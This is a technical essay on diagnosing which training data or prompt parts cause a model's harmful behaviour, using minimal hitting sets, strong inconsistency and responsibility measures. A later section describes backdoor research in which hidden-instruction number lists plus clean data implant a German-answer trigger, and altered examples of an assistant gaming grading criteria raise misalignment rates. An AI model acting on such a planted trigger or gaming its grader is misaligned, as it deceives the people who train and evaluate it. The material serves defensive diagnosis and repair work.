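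If the developer is certain to keep s, it can be treated as part of the background. Then a and b are the only components, the only harmful set is {a, b}, and the ordinary theory gives the right removals, {a} and {b}. This requires the developer to know in advance which examples suppress the harm.

### What survives of the duality theorem

Removing a set H that hits every minimal harmful set still stops the harm, because that half of the proof did not use monotonicity. If the remaining components, U ∖ H, were harmful, they would contain a minimal harmful set that H misses, which contradicts the assumption that H hits them all.

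No subset of U ∖ H contains a minimal harmful set either, so the harm stays away even if someone later removes more components. Conversely, if a removal set R contains no component of some minimal harmful set M, then removing everything except M also removes all of R and leaves a harmful set. The hitting sets are therefore exactly the removals after which the harm stays away whatever else is removed.

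In the three-example case, {a, b} has this property and {a} does not. Whether the classical answer removes too much depends on what happens to the data afterwards. If another team may later drop the safety example s to save training time, removing both harmful examples is the right choice. If s is sure to stay, removing both discards one example unnecessarily, which matters more when the components are large datasets that also teach the model something useful.

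Part of the theorem's second half also remains true. Suppose M hits every minimal removal set. Then it hits every removal set, because each one contains a minimal one. U ∖ M shares no member with M, so it is not a removal set. Removing it from U leaves M, so M is harmful. But M may not be a minimal harmful set. In the example, the only minimal set that hits both {a} and {b} is {a, b}, which is harmful but contains smaller harmful sets. An exact duality requires replacing the minimal harmful sets with strongly harmful ones, which stay harmful whatever else from U is added.

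The hitting-set guarantee requires a complete list of minimal harmful sets, and there may be no way to tell whether a search has found them all. If the test is monotone, a harmless remainder contains no harmful subset. So if removing H leaves a harmless remainder, H hits every minimal harmful set, including any the search missed. Without monotonicity, a harmless remainder may still contain a harmful set that something else suppresses. For example, if the alternating search first finds {b} and removes it, the search stops because the remaining {a, s} is harmless. But {a} is still in the data, and the harm returns if s is removed.

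The search can also return a larger removal than necessary. In the medical assistant example, deleting r3 alone is enough. But if the search first shrinks the rules to {r1}, it proposes deleting r1, finds that r3 still produces the dose, and ends by deleting both. The proof that the alternating search finds a smallest removal depends on every removal set hitting every harmful set on the list, and here the removal set {r3} does not hit {r1}.

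Greedy shrinking may be unable to reach some minimal harmful sets. For the "swordfish" prompt, all three shrinking procedures miss {1, 3} and return the whole prompt. An editor who relies on that result might delete sentence 2, one of the two instructions to reverse the text. The password then comes out backwards, so the test returns no. If someone later deletes the other reversal instruction, the password comes out forwards again.

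Proving that a harmful set is minimal also takes far more tests when adding material can undo the harm. If harm is monotone, meaning that adding components never removes it, a set of eight components needs only eight tests, each deleting one component, but otherwise all 255 proper subsets may need testing. For twenty components, the counts are 20 and up to 1,048,575. At twelve fine-tuning runs per test, testing all 255 subsets would take 3,060 runs.

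### A threshold can break monotonicity by itself

A threshold on a probability can produce violations even without safety data or conflicting rules, and even if the model follows a fixed rule and every measurement is exact. The clearest examples come from research on explaining a classifier's decision by its input features. These results apply more directly to the parts of a prompt than to training data, because they don't involve retraining.

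The research concerns which features are enough to settle a decision. A set of features is a δ-sufficient reason for a decision if, when those features keep their actual values and the others are drawn at random, the decision stays the same with probability at least δ. A prompt test takes the same form if the investigator replaces sentences with randomly chosen alternatives instead of deleting them.

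In one example, a classifier has two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its rule is f = (not x₁) or x₂, so it returns 1 unless x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The actual input is (1, 1), and the random inputs are drawn uniformly.

| Features fixed | Possible inputs | Probability that the result stays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 3/4 |
| x₁ | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| x₂ | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 |
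| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

With δ = 0.7, fixing no variables is enough, fixing only x₁ is not, and fixing both is. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses an equivalent example with the values of x₁ swapped.

The violation can't occur at δ = 1. Fixing more features only narrows the range of possible inputs, so if every input in the original range gets the same decision, every input in the narrower range does too. But when only 75% of the inputs have to get that decision, the narrower range may contain a higher proportion of exceptions.

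*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a deletion search returns more features than necessary. The classifier has three features and returns 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The actual input is (1, 1, 1). With no features fixed at their actual values, five of the eight inputs return 1, so the probability of getting 1 is 5/8. With one or two features fixed it is 1/2, and with all three it is 1. If the threshold δ is 5/8, a deletion search that starts with all three features can't drop any of them without falling below the threshold, so it returns all three, although the empty set is enough.

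In both examples, the empty set passes the test, which corresponds to a background that is already harmful. Setting the threshold above the background rate, as an investigator should do anyway, would remove these two violations but not the problem in general. Suppose the two-feature rule also requires a third feature to be 1, and the actual input is (1, 1, 1). The probability is then 3/8 with nothing fixed, 3/4 with x₃ fixed, 1/2 with x₁ and x₃ fixed, and 1 with all three fixed. At a threshold of 0.7, the background is harmless, but {x₃} passes the test and {x₁, x₃} fails it.

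### How hard the search becomes

Arenas and colleagues studied decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features. At δ = 1, a deletion search quickly finds a minimal set of features. When δ is part of the input, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal set in every case, unless P = NP. (An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.) Finding a set of the smallest possible size is hard in the same sense for every fixed δ, including 1.

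The search is the hard part. Calculating the probability for any one set of features is quick on a decision tree, so a faster harm test would not solve the problem. But these are worst-case results, and some cases are easier, such as trees in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the decision from yes to no. Arenas and colleagues also translated the problem into propositional logic and found that satisfiability solvers could handle practical instances.

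Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimal set is also hard for neural networks, even if the random inputs come from a finite dataset. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a bounded multiple of the smallest possible size, even if the dataset contains only one input.

Monotonicity holds again if the question is about the model's decisions in general rather than one decision. For each input x, we can calculate the probability that a random input z gets the same decision as x, given that z agrees with x on the features in S, and then average this probability over all inputs. In the two-feature example, the average is 5/8 with neither feature fixed, 3/4 with either one fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

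Fixing x₁ still lowers the probability for the input (1, 1), from 3/4 to 1/2. But it raises the probability by 1/4 for each of the other three inputs, so the average rises by 1/8. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average can never fall. For features with two values, fixing one more feature increases it by the average, over the values of the features already fixed, of

2P₀P₁(g₁ − g₀)².

Here P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities that the new feature is 0 or 1, and g₀ and g₁ are the probabilities that the classifier returns 1 in each case. No factor can be negative, so the increase can't be negative. The proof extends to features with many or continuous values and doesn't require the features to be independent.

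A deletion search on this average therefore returns a minimal set. If the random inputs come from a finite dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that classifies inputs in polynomial time. The duality theorem also applies, because its proof requires only a monotone yes-or-no test. Listing every minimal set may still be infeasible, since Bassan and colleagues construct classifiers for which the number of minimal sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

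However, the average doesn't explain a particular harmful output. It identifies features that usually determine the model's decisions, and it counts a harmless decision that stays harmless the same as a harmful one that stays harmful. It could help an operator who reuses one prompt template with many different settings, but not an investigator with a single transcript.

Averaging a harm rate over many questions doesn't restore monotonicity either. Kaczér and colleagues averaged their rates over 24 questions, and adding 270 safe examples still made harmful datasets harmless. The proof by Bassan and colleagues works because its average covers every value the fixed features could have taken. A harm test uses the actual sentences or training examples and averages only over questions, answers and training runs.

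## Restoring the duality when the harm test is not monotone

When adding material can undo the harm, the classical calculation goes wrong because it counts every minimal harmful set, including those that other material in the collection makes harmless. In *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht (2017) solved this problem for logic by counting only the sets that stay inconsistent no matter what else from the collection is added. The duality then holds exactly, but checking whether a set meets this condition can take a huge number of tests.

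### A consistent program with an inconsistent part

Their example is an answer set program with two rules:

- a if not a and not b
- b

Here "not b" means that the program doesn't derive b. An answer set is a set of statements that matches what the rules derive when "not b" counts as true exactly when b is outside the set. A program with no answer set is inconsistent.

The first rule has no answer set by itself. If we leave a out of the set, the rule derives it. If we put a in, the rule no longer applies, so nothing supports a. Adding b also stops the rule from applying, so the full program has the answer set {b}. The program is therefore consistent and needs no repair. But the first rule alone is a minimal inconsistent subset, so the classical calculation would delete it.

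The mixtures of Kaczér and colleagues behave the same way. Even when the safe examples have already made a mixture harmless, the classical calculation would still remove some of the bad advice.

### Strongly harmful sets

Brewka and colleagues call a subset H of a knowledge base K strongly K-inconsistent if H and all its supersets within K are inconsistent. In the general vocabulary, S is strongly harmful if every set T with S ⊆ T ⊆ U is harmful. S is a minimal strongly harmful set if none of its proper subsets is strongly harmful.

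The two-rule program has no strongly inconsistent subsets, because the whole program is consistent. More generally, strongly harmful sets exist exactly when U is harmful. If the test is monotone, every harmful set is strongly harmful, so the new definition agrees with the old one.

Whether a set is strongly harmful depends on the collection around it. Deleting components outside a strongly harmful set leaves it strongly harmful, but adding a safety example to U could change that. Deletion can also make other sets strongly harmful. In the two-rule program, for example, deleting b makes the first rule strongly inconsistent.

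Ulbricht (2019), in *Understanding Inconsistency*, describes a strongly inconsistent set as a conflict plus whatever stops the rest of the knowledge base from resolving it. In the phone-number prompt, sentence c asks for the number and is harmful alone. Sentence b forbids revealing the number and would suppress the harm, but sentence a cancels b. The only minimal strongly harmful set is therefore {a, c}, where c causes the harm and a stops b from suppressing it.

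### The generalized theorem

The classical theorem holds for every harm test once strongly harmful sets replace harmful ones:

*A set is a minimal removal set exactly when it is a minimal hitting set of the collection of all minimal strongly harmful sets.*

Brewka and colleagues state it in terms of what remains after the removal. The minimal hitting sets are the complements of the maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets that become inconsistent however we enlarge them within K. Ulbricht proves this directly, but there is also a short proof that reuses the classical theorem:

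1. Define a second test, h\*, which answers yes for a set S if S is strongly harmful and no otherwise.
2. This test is monotone. If S is strongly harmful and T contains S, then every set between T and U also lies between S and U, so it is harmful. T is therefore strongly harmful too.
3. The classical theorem applies to h\*. The minimal hitting sets of the minimal strongly harmful sets are thus the minimal sets R for which U ∖ R is not strongly harmful.
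4. U ∖ R is not strongly harmful exactly when some set between U ∖ R and U is harmless. Any such set has the form U ∖ Q, where Q is part of R. The condition in step 3 therefore means that R contains a removal set Q.
5. A minimal set that contains a removal set is itself a minimal removal set, which completes the proof.

The second half of the duality returns as well: the minimal hitting sets of the minimal removal sets are the minimal strongly harmful sets.

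The proof needs only a finite collection and a fixed verdict for each subset, and does not depend on logic. The background also no longer has to be harmless, provided some subset of U is. For example, a pretrained model may already misbehave, as long as some selection of the fine-tuning data corrects it.

When a safety example s can offset only one of two harmful examples, a and b, neither {a} nor {b} is strongly harmful, because adding s makes each harmless. The only minimal strongly harmful set is {a, b}. Its minimal hitting sets, {a} and {b}, are the correct removals. The theorem also corrects the result for the medical assistant. Rule r1 is harmful alone, but r2 overrides it, so the only minimal strongly harmful set is {r3}, and deleting r3 is enough.

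The theorem covers only minimal hitting sets. The set {a, s} also hits {a, b}, but removing {a, s} leaves nothing to offset b. A developer who removes more than a minimal hitting set therefore needs to test the result again. If the harm must not return no matter what anyone removes later, the developer still needs to hit the ordinary minimal harmful sets, and Ulbricht proves a separate duality for that case.

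It is also risky to discard components that belong to no minimal strongly harmful set before the search begins. Ulbricht, Thimm and Brewka (2018), in *Measuring Strong Inconsistency*, give an example with five rules:

- r1: a if not a and b
- r2: a if not c and not d
- r3: b
- r4: c
- r5: d

Rules r1 and r3 conflict. Rule r2 could resolve the conflict by deriving *a*, but r4 and r5 each prevent this. The minimal strongly inconsistent sets are {r1, r3, r4} and {r1, r3, r5}, so an editor can delete r1, delete r3, or delete both r4 and r5. Rule r2 is in neither set, but deleting r4 and r5 works only if r2 is present. A safety example could play the same role as r2 if two other groups of data each make it ineffective.

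### What it costs to confirm a strongly harmful set

One test shows that a set is harmful, but showing that it is strongly harmful can take one test for every set that contains it. Suppose a developer has sorted the training data into 20 groups and suspects five of them. Each of the other 15 can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations to test. At twelve fine-tuning runs per test, that is 393,216 runs. A single harmless combination refutes the claim, so the developer has to test them all only if the claim is true. Larger suspected sets take far fewer tests to confirm. If the set has 15 of the 20 groups, there are only 32 combinations.

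To show that the set is also minimal, the developer needs only, for each of the five groups, one harmless set that contains the other four. Finding those sets may take a long search.

A developer who knows the data can often run far fewer tests. If only three of the 15 other groups can undo the harm, the developer can leave out the other twelve and test the eight combinations of those three. If the three groups also never add to the harm, one test with all three present is enough.

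In logic, the worst-case difficulty depends on how hard it is to check one set for consistency. For answer set programs without "or" in their conclusions, that check is NP-complete, which means roughly that a consistent set has a short proof of its consistency, but finding the proof may be hard. Ulbricht shows that recognising a strongly inconsistent set is then coNP-complete, the same class as recognising an ordinary inconsistent program. Having to consider all larger sets does not raise the complexity class, because one larger set and an answer set for it are a short proof that the original set is not strongly inconsistent. In some other logics, the problem moves up a full level in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes.

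Ulbricht also constructs a logic in which checking consistency takes only polynomial time but recognising strong inconsistency is coNP-complete. Neural models are closer to this case, because each retraining is slow but its time grows only moderately with the amount of data. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of larger sets to check.

### Working down from the whole collection

Brewka and colleagues give a general algorithm that finds every strongly inconsistent subset, starting with the largest:

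1. Test the whole knowledge base. If it is consistent, stop.
2. Consider the sets that are one element smaller than those found so far. Skip any set unless adding back each missing element gives a strongly inconsistent set.
3. Test the sets that are left. Those that are inconsistent are also strongly inconsistent.
4. Repeat with the next smaller size, and stop when a round finds nothing new.

The worst-case running time is proportional to 2ⁿ × n × f(n), where n is the number of elements and f(n) is the time one consistency check takes. If the result of each test is saved, a search over 20 groups of training data needs at most 1,048,576 tests.

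Someone who wants only a smallest removal can stop much earlier, at the first harmless set the algorithm finds. Every larger set has already tested harmful, so no smaller removal works. With 20 groups, this takes at most 211 tests if removing two groups is enough. If five must be removed, it takes at most 21,700 tests, which is still fewer than the 32,768 needed to confirm one strongly harmful set of five. Testing removals in order of size therefore makes sense for a few dozen groups and a small removal, and it doesn't require monotonicity. With 100 groups, however, testing every removal of up to five groups takes about 79 million tests.

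The alternating search between candidates and missed sets also works again if every set on its list is strongly harmful. When a minimal candidate H fails, the remainder U ∖ H is strongly harmful without any further tests, because putting back any part of H restores some set on the list in full, and that set is harmful whatever else is present. Shrinking the remainder to a smaller strongly harmful set is the step that takes many tests, and the search needs it to rule out many candidates at once.

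Solvers make such searches more practical for logic programs. *Reasoning About Strong Inconsistency in ASP* (2020) adapts algorithms from monotone logics to answer set programs and reports promising first experiments. Janota and Marques-Silva's *On Minimal Corrections in ASP* studies how to compute a minimal set of rules whose removal makes a contradictory program consistent.

### Testing only some of the larger sets

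A developer who can't run 32,768 retrainings might test a random sample of the larger sets. But even if all 100 sets in a sample prove harmful, about 3% of the larger sets could still be harmless, as with the 5% subsets of the career advice. That is more than 900 sets, and any one of them would show that the suspected set is not strongly harmful.

The chance of finding an exception in the sample depends on what undoes the harm. If adding three particular groups together undoes it, one in eight of the larger sets contains all three, and a sample of 100 will almost certainly include one. If those three groups undo the harm only when four others are absent, the share of larger sets that are exceptions falls to one in 128, and a sample of 100 will miss them all about 46% of the time.

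Random sampling also mostly tests the wrong sets. A typical sample includes seven or eight of the 15 other groups, whereas a small removal leaves nearly all of them in place. Only 121 of the 32,768 larger sets are missing two or fewer of those groups, so 100 random samples will usually include none of the 121. If tests show that all 121 are harmful, any removal of one or two groups that stops the harm must include a member of the suspected set. Another 90 tests would cover every other removal of one or two groups.

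All of these results assume that each subset has a fixed verdict, so they don't address randomness in answers and training runs. If each verdict has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, checking 32,768 harmful sets produces about 655 false "no" verdicts, any one of which would wrongly refute the claim. Repeating every test that returns "no" removes most of these errors with few extra tests. A false "yes" is harder to notice, and it could make the check miss the only harmless set.

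### Repair by adding material

If adding material can undo a harm, a repair can add material as well as delete it. In one of Ulbricht's examples, a self-driving car must never injure anyone, and driving while someone is in the street causes an injury. The car drives on a green light unless something is abnormal. When the light is green and a man is still in the street, the rules contradict each other. Deleting any of them seems unreasonable, but adding a rule that treats people in the street as abnormal keeps the car still and resolves the contradiction.

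Ulbricht's general version starts with a knowledge base K and a separate set G of possible additions. A repair may delete members of K, add members of G, or both. A set of changes is a non-repair if neither it nor any of its subsets restores consistency. Each maximal non-repair leaves out a set of available changes, and the minimal hitting sets of these left-out sets are the minimal repairs.

For example, suppose the developer with a, b and s can also add t, a second safety example that would offset the remaining harmful one. The four possible changes are to delete a, delete b, delete s or add t. The only maximal non-repair is to delete s, which leaves out the other three changes, so the minimal repairs are to delete a, delete b or add t. The proof is the same as before, with changes in place of components.

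The theory also allows an editor to modify a rule. In another of Ulbricht's examples, the forecast was for sunshine but it is raining, so the rules about carrying an umbrella conflict. An editor can weaken the rule that the forecast is always right, so that it applies only when no observation contradicts the forecast, instead of deleting the forecast. Similarly, a developer can relabel a training example or, as Goodfire did, swap the preferred and rejected answers. Ulbricht also shows how to protect trusted formulas by counting any set without them as inconsistent. A developer can protect safety data in the same way.

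For training data, G could be a pool of safety examples like those of Kaczér and colleagues. The theory can find the minimal additions only within a pool chosen in advance, and each group added to the pool doubles the number of combinations.

Brewka and colleagues give several reasons to keep deletion as an option. It is often unclear which additions to choose and how to justify them, an error may be more likely than a gap, and some conflicts can't be resolved by adding anything. Deletion is also worth keeping as an option for fine-tuning, because adding harmless data may only confine the harm to certain prompts, as in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues.

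### Repairs that are not subsets

Some changes to training can't be described as keeping or removing a component. Paulo and colleagues found that repeating examples can bring misalignment back. The order of harmful and safe data can also matter. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) extends Reiter's theory to similar problems in systems that change over time. In a power network, for instance, an unexplained circuit-breaker opening followed by an unexplained voltage drop means something different from the same two events in reverse order.

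Their theory starts with a space of hypotheses and an order of preference among them. A hypothesis may be a set of faults, a count of how often each fault occurred, a sequence of faults, or a number such as the drift of a sensor. It is a candidate if some possible behaviour of the system matches both the hypothesis and the observations. The minimal diagnosis is the set of candidates to which no other candidate is preferred, provided that each remaining candidate is less preferred than at least one of them. For training, a hypothesis could specify how many times to show each group of data, or in what order.

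If every non-empty set of hypotheses has at least one most preferred member, and only finitely many, then there is always at least one minimal diagnosis, and only finitely many. Counts and sequences of faults meet this condition under the usual orders of preference, but continuous values do not. Suppose the harm rate falls steadily as a developer lowers the weight of a group of examples, and equals the threshold at a weight of 0.6. The harm test is positive at 0.6 and negative at every lower weight. There is no smallest sufficient reduction, because a weight slightly closer to 0.6 would always work too. Restricting the weights to steps of 0.05 avoids the problem and gives a weight of 0.55.

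The algorithms of Grastien and colleagues use a solver to check whether a whole set of hypotheses, which may be infinite, contains a candidate. Retraining a model tests only one hypothesis at a time, so a developer would have to limit the number of repetitions or training stages before starting the search.

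## What a minimal set says about responsibility

An investigator can't determine which component is at fault from a list of minimal sets, even if the list is complete and correct. Every component in a minimal harmful set is needed for that set to produce the harm, but some of them may be perfectly good.

### Correct axioms in a minimal set

*Interactive ontology debugging* (Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with the axioms "A is a B", "B is a C", "C is a D" and "D is an R". The user is certain that an object w is an A and not an R, but the axioms entail that it is an R. The four axioms form the only minimal conflict, and deleting any one of them is a minimal repair. If the user then adds that w is a B and not a C, the only minimal repair is to delete the second axiom, and the other three stay even though they belonged to the original minimal conflict.

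A few such answers can be enough to identify the right repair, even in a large case. Shchekotykhin and colleagues choose each question to reduce uncertainty about the repair as much as possible. They needed five questions on average for an ontology with more than 33,000 axioms.

Lambrix (2019), in *Completing and Debugging Ontologies*, defines a repair so that it may delete only axioms that an expert calls false. In the whale example, this rules out three of the four minimal repairs and leaves {a2, a4}. Lambrix warns that a repair chosen by logic alone may be false in the domain. This definition depends on the expert's judgment, which most of the work Lambrix surveys assumes is always right.

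An expert can check whether an axiom is true, but many training examples make no claim that could be true or false. In a recent series of experiments, for example, training on lists of numbers caused an unwanted behaviour.

### Clean data that a backdoor needs

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that harmless data can be necessary for a backdoor. They gave a model a hidden instruction to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a certain name. None of the lists contained a German word. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples and asked it ordinary questions.

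The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when the question contained the name. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which answered prompts without the name and were written without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question contained the name and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because a model trained on the altered examples alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German. Even with 100,000 altered examples and no clean data, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

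A second experiment concerned misalignment. The altered examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task, under a system prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on the altered examples alone. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7% under the same prompt but only 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt. Both training sets had 970 examples, so the mixture contained only about 194 altered ones. Since neither set contains the other, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone added clean data to all 970 altered examples.

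Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on a regression with two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers, for example) and the trigger:

1. Every altered example contains both features, so these examples can't show which feature goes with the unwanted trait.
2. The regression penalises large changes from the original model. The task is a much stronger feature than a name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change.
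3. Ordinary questions may contain the name, but they don't contain the task, so the trait doesn't appear.
4. Clean examples contain the task without the trait. Linking the trait to the task now gives wrong predictions, so the regression links it to the name instead.

The share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of altered and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the altered one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalties for linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 altered examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

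The model's activations fit this account. Training on altered examples alone shifted them slightly towards German, by 100 units on prompts with the name and 51 on prompts with other names. Training on the mixture shifted them by 600 units on prompts with the name and hardly at all on the others. But the regression can't explain why 50,000 altered examples, without any clean data, were enough to create the backdoor in another model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

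### Two equal repairs

If an investigator treats the 5,000 altered examples as one component and the 100,000 clean ones as another, neither produces the German answers alone, but together they do. Adding the clean data therefore turns a harmless set into a harmful one. This case is consistent with a monotone test, which would be violated only if a harmful set were contained in a larger harmless one.

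Smaller blocks might break monotonicity. With only 500 altered examples and 25,000 clean ones, the rate of German answers peaked at 10% in one run and 24% in another. With 200,000 clean examples instead, it peaked at 0% and 2%, probably because many training batches then contained no altered example. If the larger collection includes the smaller one, this breaks monotonicity at a threshold of 5%. Moderate amounts of clean data would then enable the backdoor, while large amounts would suppress it.

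The classical theory works with two blocks. The only minimal harmful set contains both, so deleting either the altered data or the clean data is a minimal removal that stops the German answers. The theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Weighting the blocks by size would favour deleting the 5,000 altered examples, but it would not settle the choice for Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the same backdoor from 15,000 altered and 15,000 clean examples.

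The two repairs have different effects if the developer adds data later. If the developer deletes only the clean block, the altered examples remain, and another clean dataset of the same kind could bring the backdoor back. An investigator can account for this by enlarging the collection. Suppose it contains one altered block and three clean blocks, any of which would complete the backdoor. The minimal removals are then the altered block alone or all three clean blocks, so the smallest repair is to delete the altered block. If the collection instead had three altered blocks and one clean block, the smallest repair would be to delete the clean block. The first collection is more realistic because clean data is common and altered data is rare, but the harm test doesn't measure how common each kind is.

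### Background as a choice about blame

The investigator could also declare the clean data to be background. *Direct computation of diagnoses for ontology debugging* notes that nothing in the background can count as faulty during the search, so the altered block would then be the only minimal harmful set and the only minimal removal. This is probably the right conclusion, but the investigator has assumed it. Declaring the altered data to be background instead would put all the blame on the clean data.

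People make the same choice when they talk about causes. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but almost everyone calls the match the cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains this by saying that causes tend to be the abnormal factors. Forests almost always have oxygen, so it is rarely useful to ask what would have happened without it, and oxygen counts as a condition. What counts as normal depends on moral rules and agreed conventions as well as on how often something happens. For example, when a seat belt breaks in a crash, a court may call the belt a cause of death if it fell short of the legal standard, but blame the circumstances of the crash if it met the standard.

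By this criterion the altered lists are the cause, since someone produced them under a hidden instruction and the clean lists are ordinary model output. But Halpern concedes that normality gives the modeller a lot of freedom. The modeller can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ordering of what is more or less normal, and so has to defend that choice.

That defence is harder when nobody has tampered with the data. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unnoticed trait, its outputs could act as the altered data, its subject as the trigger, and the other models' outputs as the clean data. All the suppliers may have followed the same procedures. A standard for training data agreed in advance would be a better basis for choosing the background than a judgement made after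 the harm is known.

The experiment also shows the limits of what a supplier can prove by testing its own data. An auditor who fine-tuned one model on only the altered lists and another on only the clean lists would have found no German answers from either. Even with a monotone test, two sets that are harmless separately can be harmful together. With twenty suppliers, an auditor would need twenty tests to check each dataset separately and another 190 to check every pair, and some harms may appear only when three datasets are combined. The full mixture needs only one test, but that test finds the backdoor only if its questions contain the trigger.

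### Degrees of responsibility

A component is either in a minimal set or not, but blame seems to come in degrees. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose measuring a component's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that component. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to vote differently before any one vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. A component that no such changes could make decisive has responsibility 0.

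For a harm test, the changes are removals. To score a component x, look for a smallest set Γ of other components such that the harm persists after removing Γ but stops when x goes too. If the test is monotone, the set formed by Γ and x is a minimal removal set. It must contain some minimal removal set R, and R must include x, because otherwise removing Γ would already have stopped the harm. R without x then meets the same two conditions as Γ. Since no smaller set than Γ does, R consists of exactly Γ and x. The degree of responsibility of x is therefore

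1 / (size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains x).

| Example | Minimal removal sets | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Whale ontology | {a1, a3}, {a1, a4}, {a2, a3}, {a2, a4} | 1/2 for each axiom |
| Full adder | {X1}, {X2, N2}, {X2, R} | 1 for X1; 1/2 for X2, N2 and R; 0 for N1 |
| Four data groups (two with the recipe, two that train compliance) | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1/2 for each group |
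| Altered and clean data | {altered}, {clean} | 1 for each block |
| Five copies of a malicious instruction, each sufficient | all five together | 1/5 for each copy |

When two components are both necessary, each gets full responsibility, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total. This is why the clean data scores as high as the altered data. The measure also doesn't detect errors, since the true axioms about whales get the same score as the false ones.

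Redundancy lowers responsibility scores. An attacker who plants five copies of an instruction reduces the responsibility of each to 1/5, even though the extra copies make the attack harder to remove. Chockler and Halpern note that engineers can use the same measure for fault tolerance. If every component has a responsibility of at most 1/3 for a system's success, the system can survive any two failures. Similarly, a harmful behaviour is harder to remove when every part has a low score.

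Responsibility also depends on grouping. In one of Halpern's examples, two voters support the winner, one with a block of eight votes and the other with a block of three. If neither can split their block, the first voter has responsibility 1 and the second has none. If both can, the second voter's responsibility rises to 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had a thousand.

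The altered lists are a similar case. With the clean data fixed, training on 500 altered examples still led to some German answers, but training on 400 led to none. If only their number matters, stopping the behaviour completely requires removing between 4,501 and 4,600 of the 5,000. The block as a whole has responsibility 1, and each example in it has about 1/4,500.

Halpern concedes that the definition is "naive" and suggests variants, such as weighting each component or counting how many different changes would make it decisive. Each variant requires further choices about what to count.

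### Diagnoses as causes

The link between minimal removal sets and responsibility also holds in Reiter's theory. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) states it in terms of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular event rather than of such events in general. A component is a counterfactual cause of a malfunction, meaning that changing it alone would remove the contradiction, exactly when it is a diagnosis by itself. It is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis, whose other members are the components that must change with it. Programs that compute diagnoses can therefore also compute responsibility scores, which engineers can use to decide which parts to inspect first.

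Bertossi states this result for models that specify how working parts behave but not how faulty parts behave. In such models, adding parts to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, so the monotonicity condition holds. When it doesn't hold, responsibility scores can mislead. In the "swordfish" prompt, two instructions to reverse the text cancel each other out, so the password would still appear if both were removed. But removing only one stops the password from appearing, so each instruction has responsibility 1.

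Halpern also discusses a related legal test, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under it, an event is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. Halpern objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". A harm test supplies a definition, and if it is monotone, the NESS causes are the members of the minimal harmful sets. These are also the components with a responsibility above zero. If x belongs to a minimal harmful set M, removing everything outside M leaves the harm in place, and removing x as well stops it, so x has a responsibility above zero. Conversely, if x belongs to a minimal removal set R, putting x back after removing R restores the harm, so some minimal harmful set contains x.

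Tests on subsets can't show which of two sufficient causes actually produced the output. Chockler and Halpern use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A causal model that records only who threw gives each of them responsibility 1/2, while one that also records whose rock hit the bottle can show that Billy didn't cause the break. The same problem could arise with the two data groups that contain the recipe. If the trained model learned the recipe from group 1 before it reached group 2, an investigator might want to blame only group 1, but the harm test on subsets scores them equally. Copies of the model saved during training could provide a record of when it learned the recipe.

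The score also leaves out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as a person's expected responsibility, given their beliefs before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A developer who saw a 10% chance that adding a clean dataset would complete a backdoor would have a degree of blame of 0.1 for adding it. One who had never heard of the effect would have none, although a court might ask what the developer should have known. Chockler and Halpern don't offer either measure as an account of moral responsibility, which would also have to include intentions and the available alternatives.

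### Contesting a decision

Yang and colleagues proposed giving minimal removal sets to people affected by an automated decision. Someone who can show that the decision depended on a few training examples, and that those examples are mislabelled or irrelevant, has an argument for overturning the decision.

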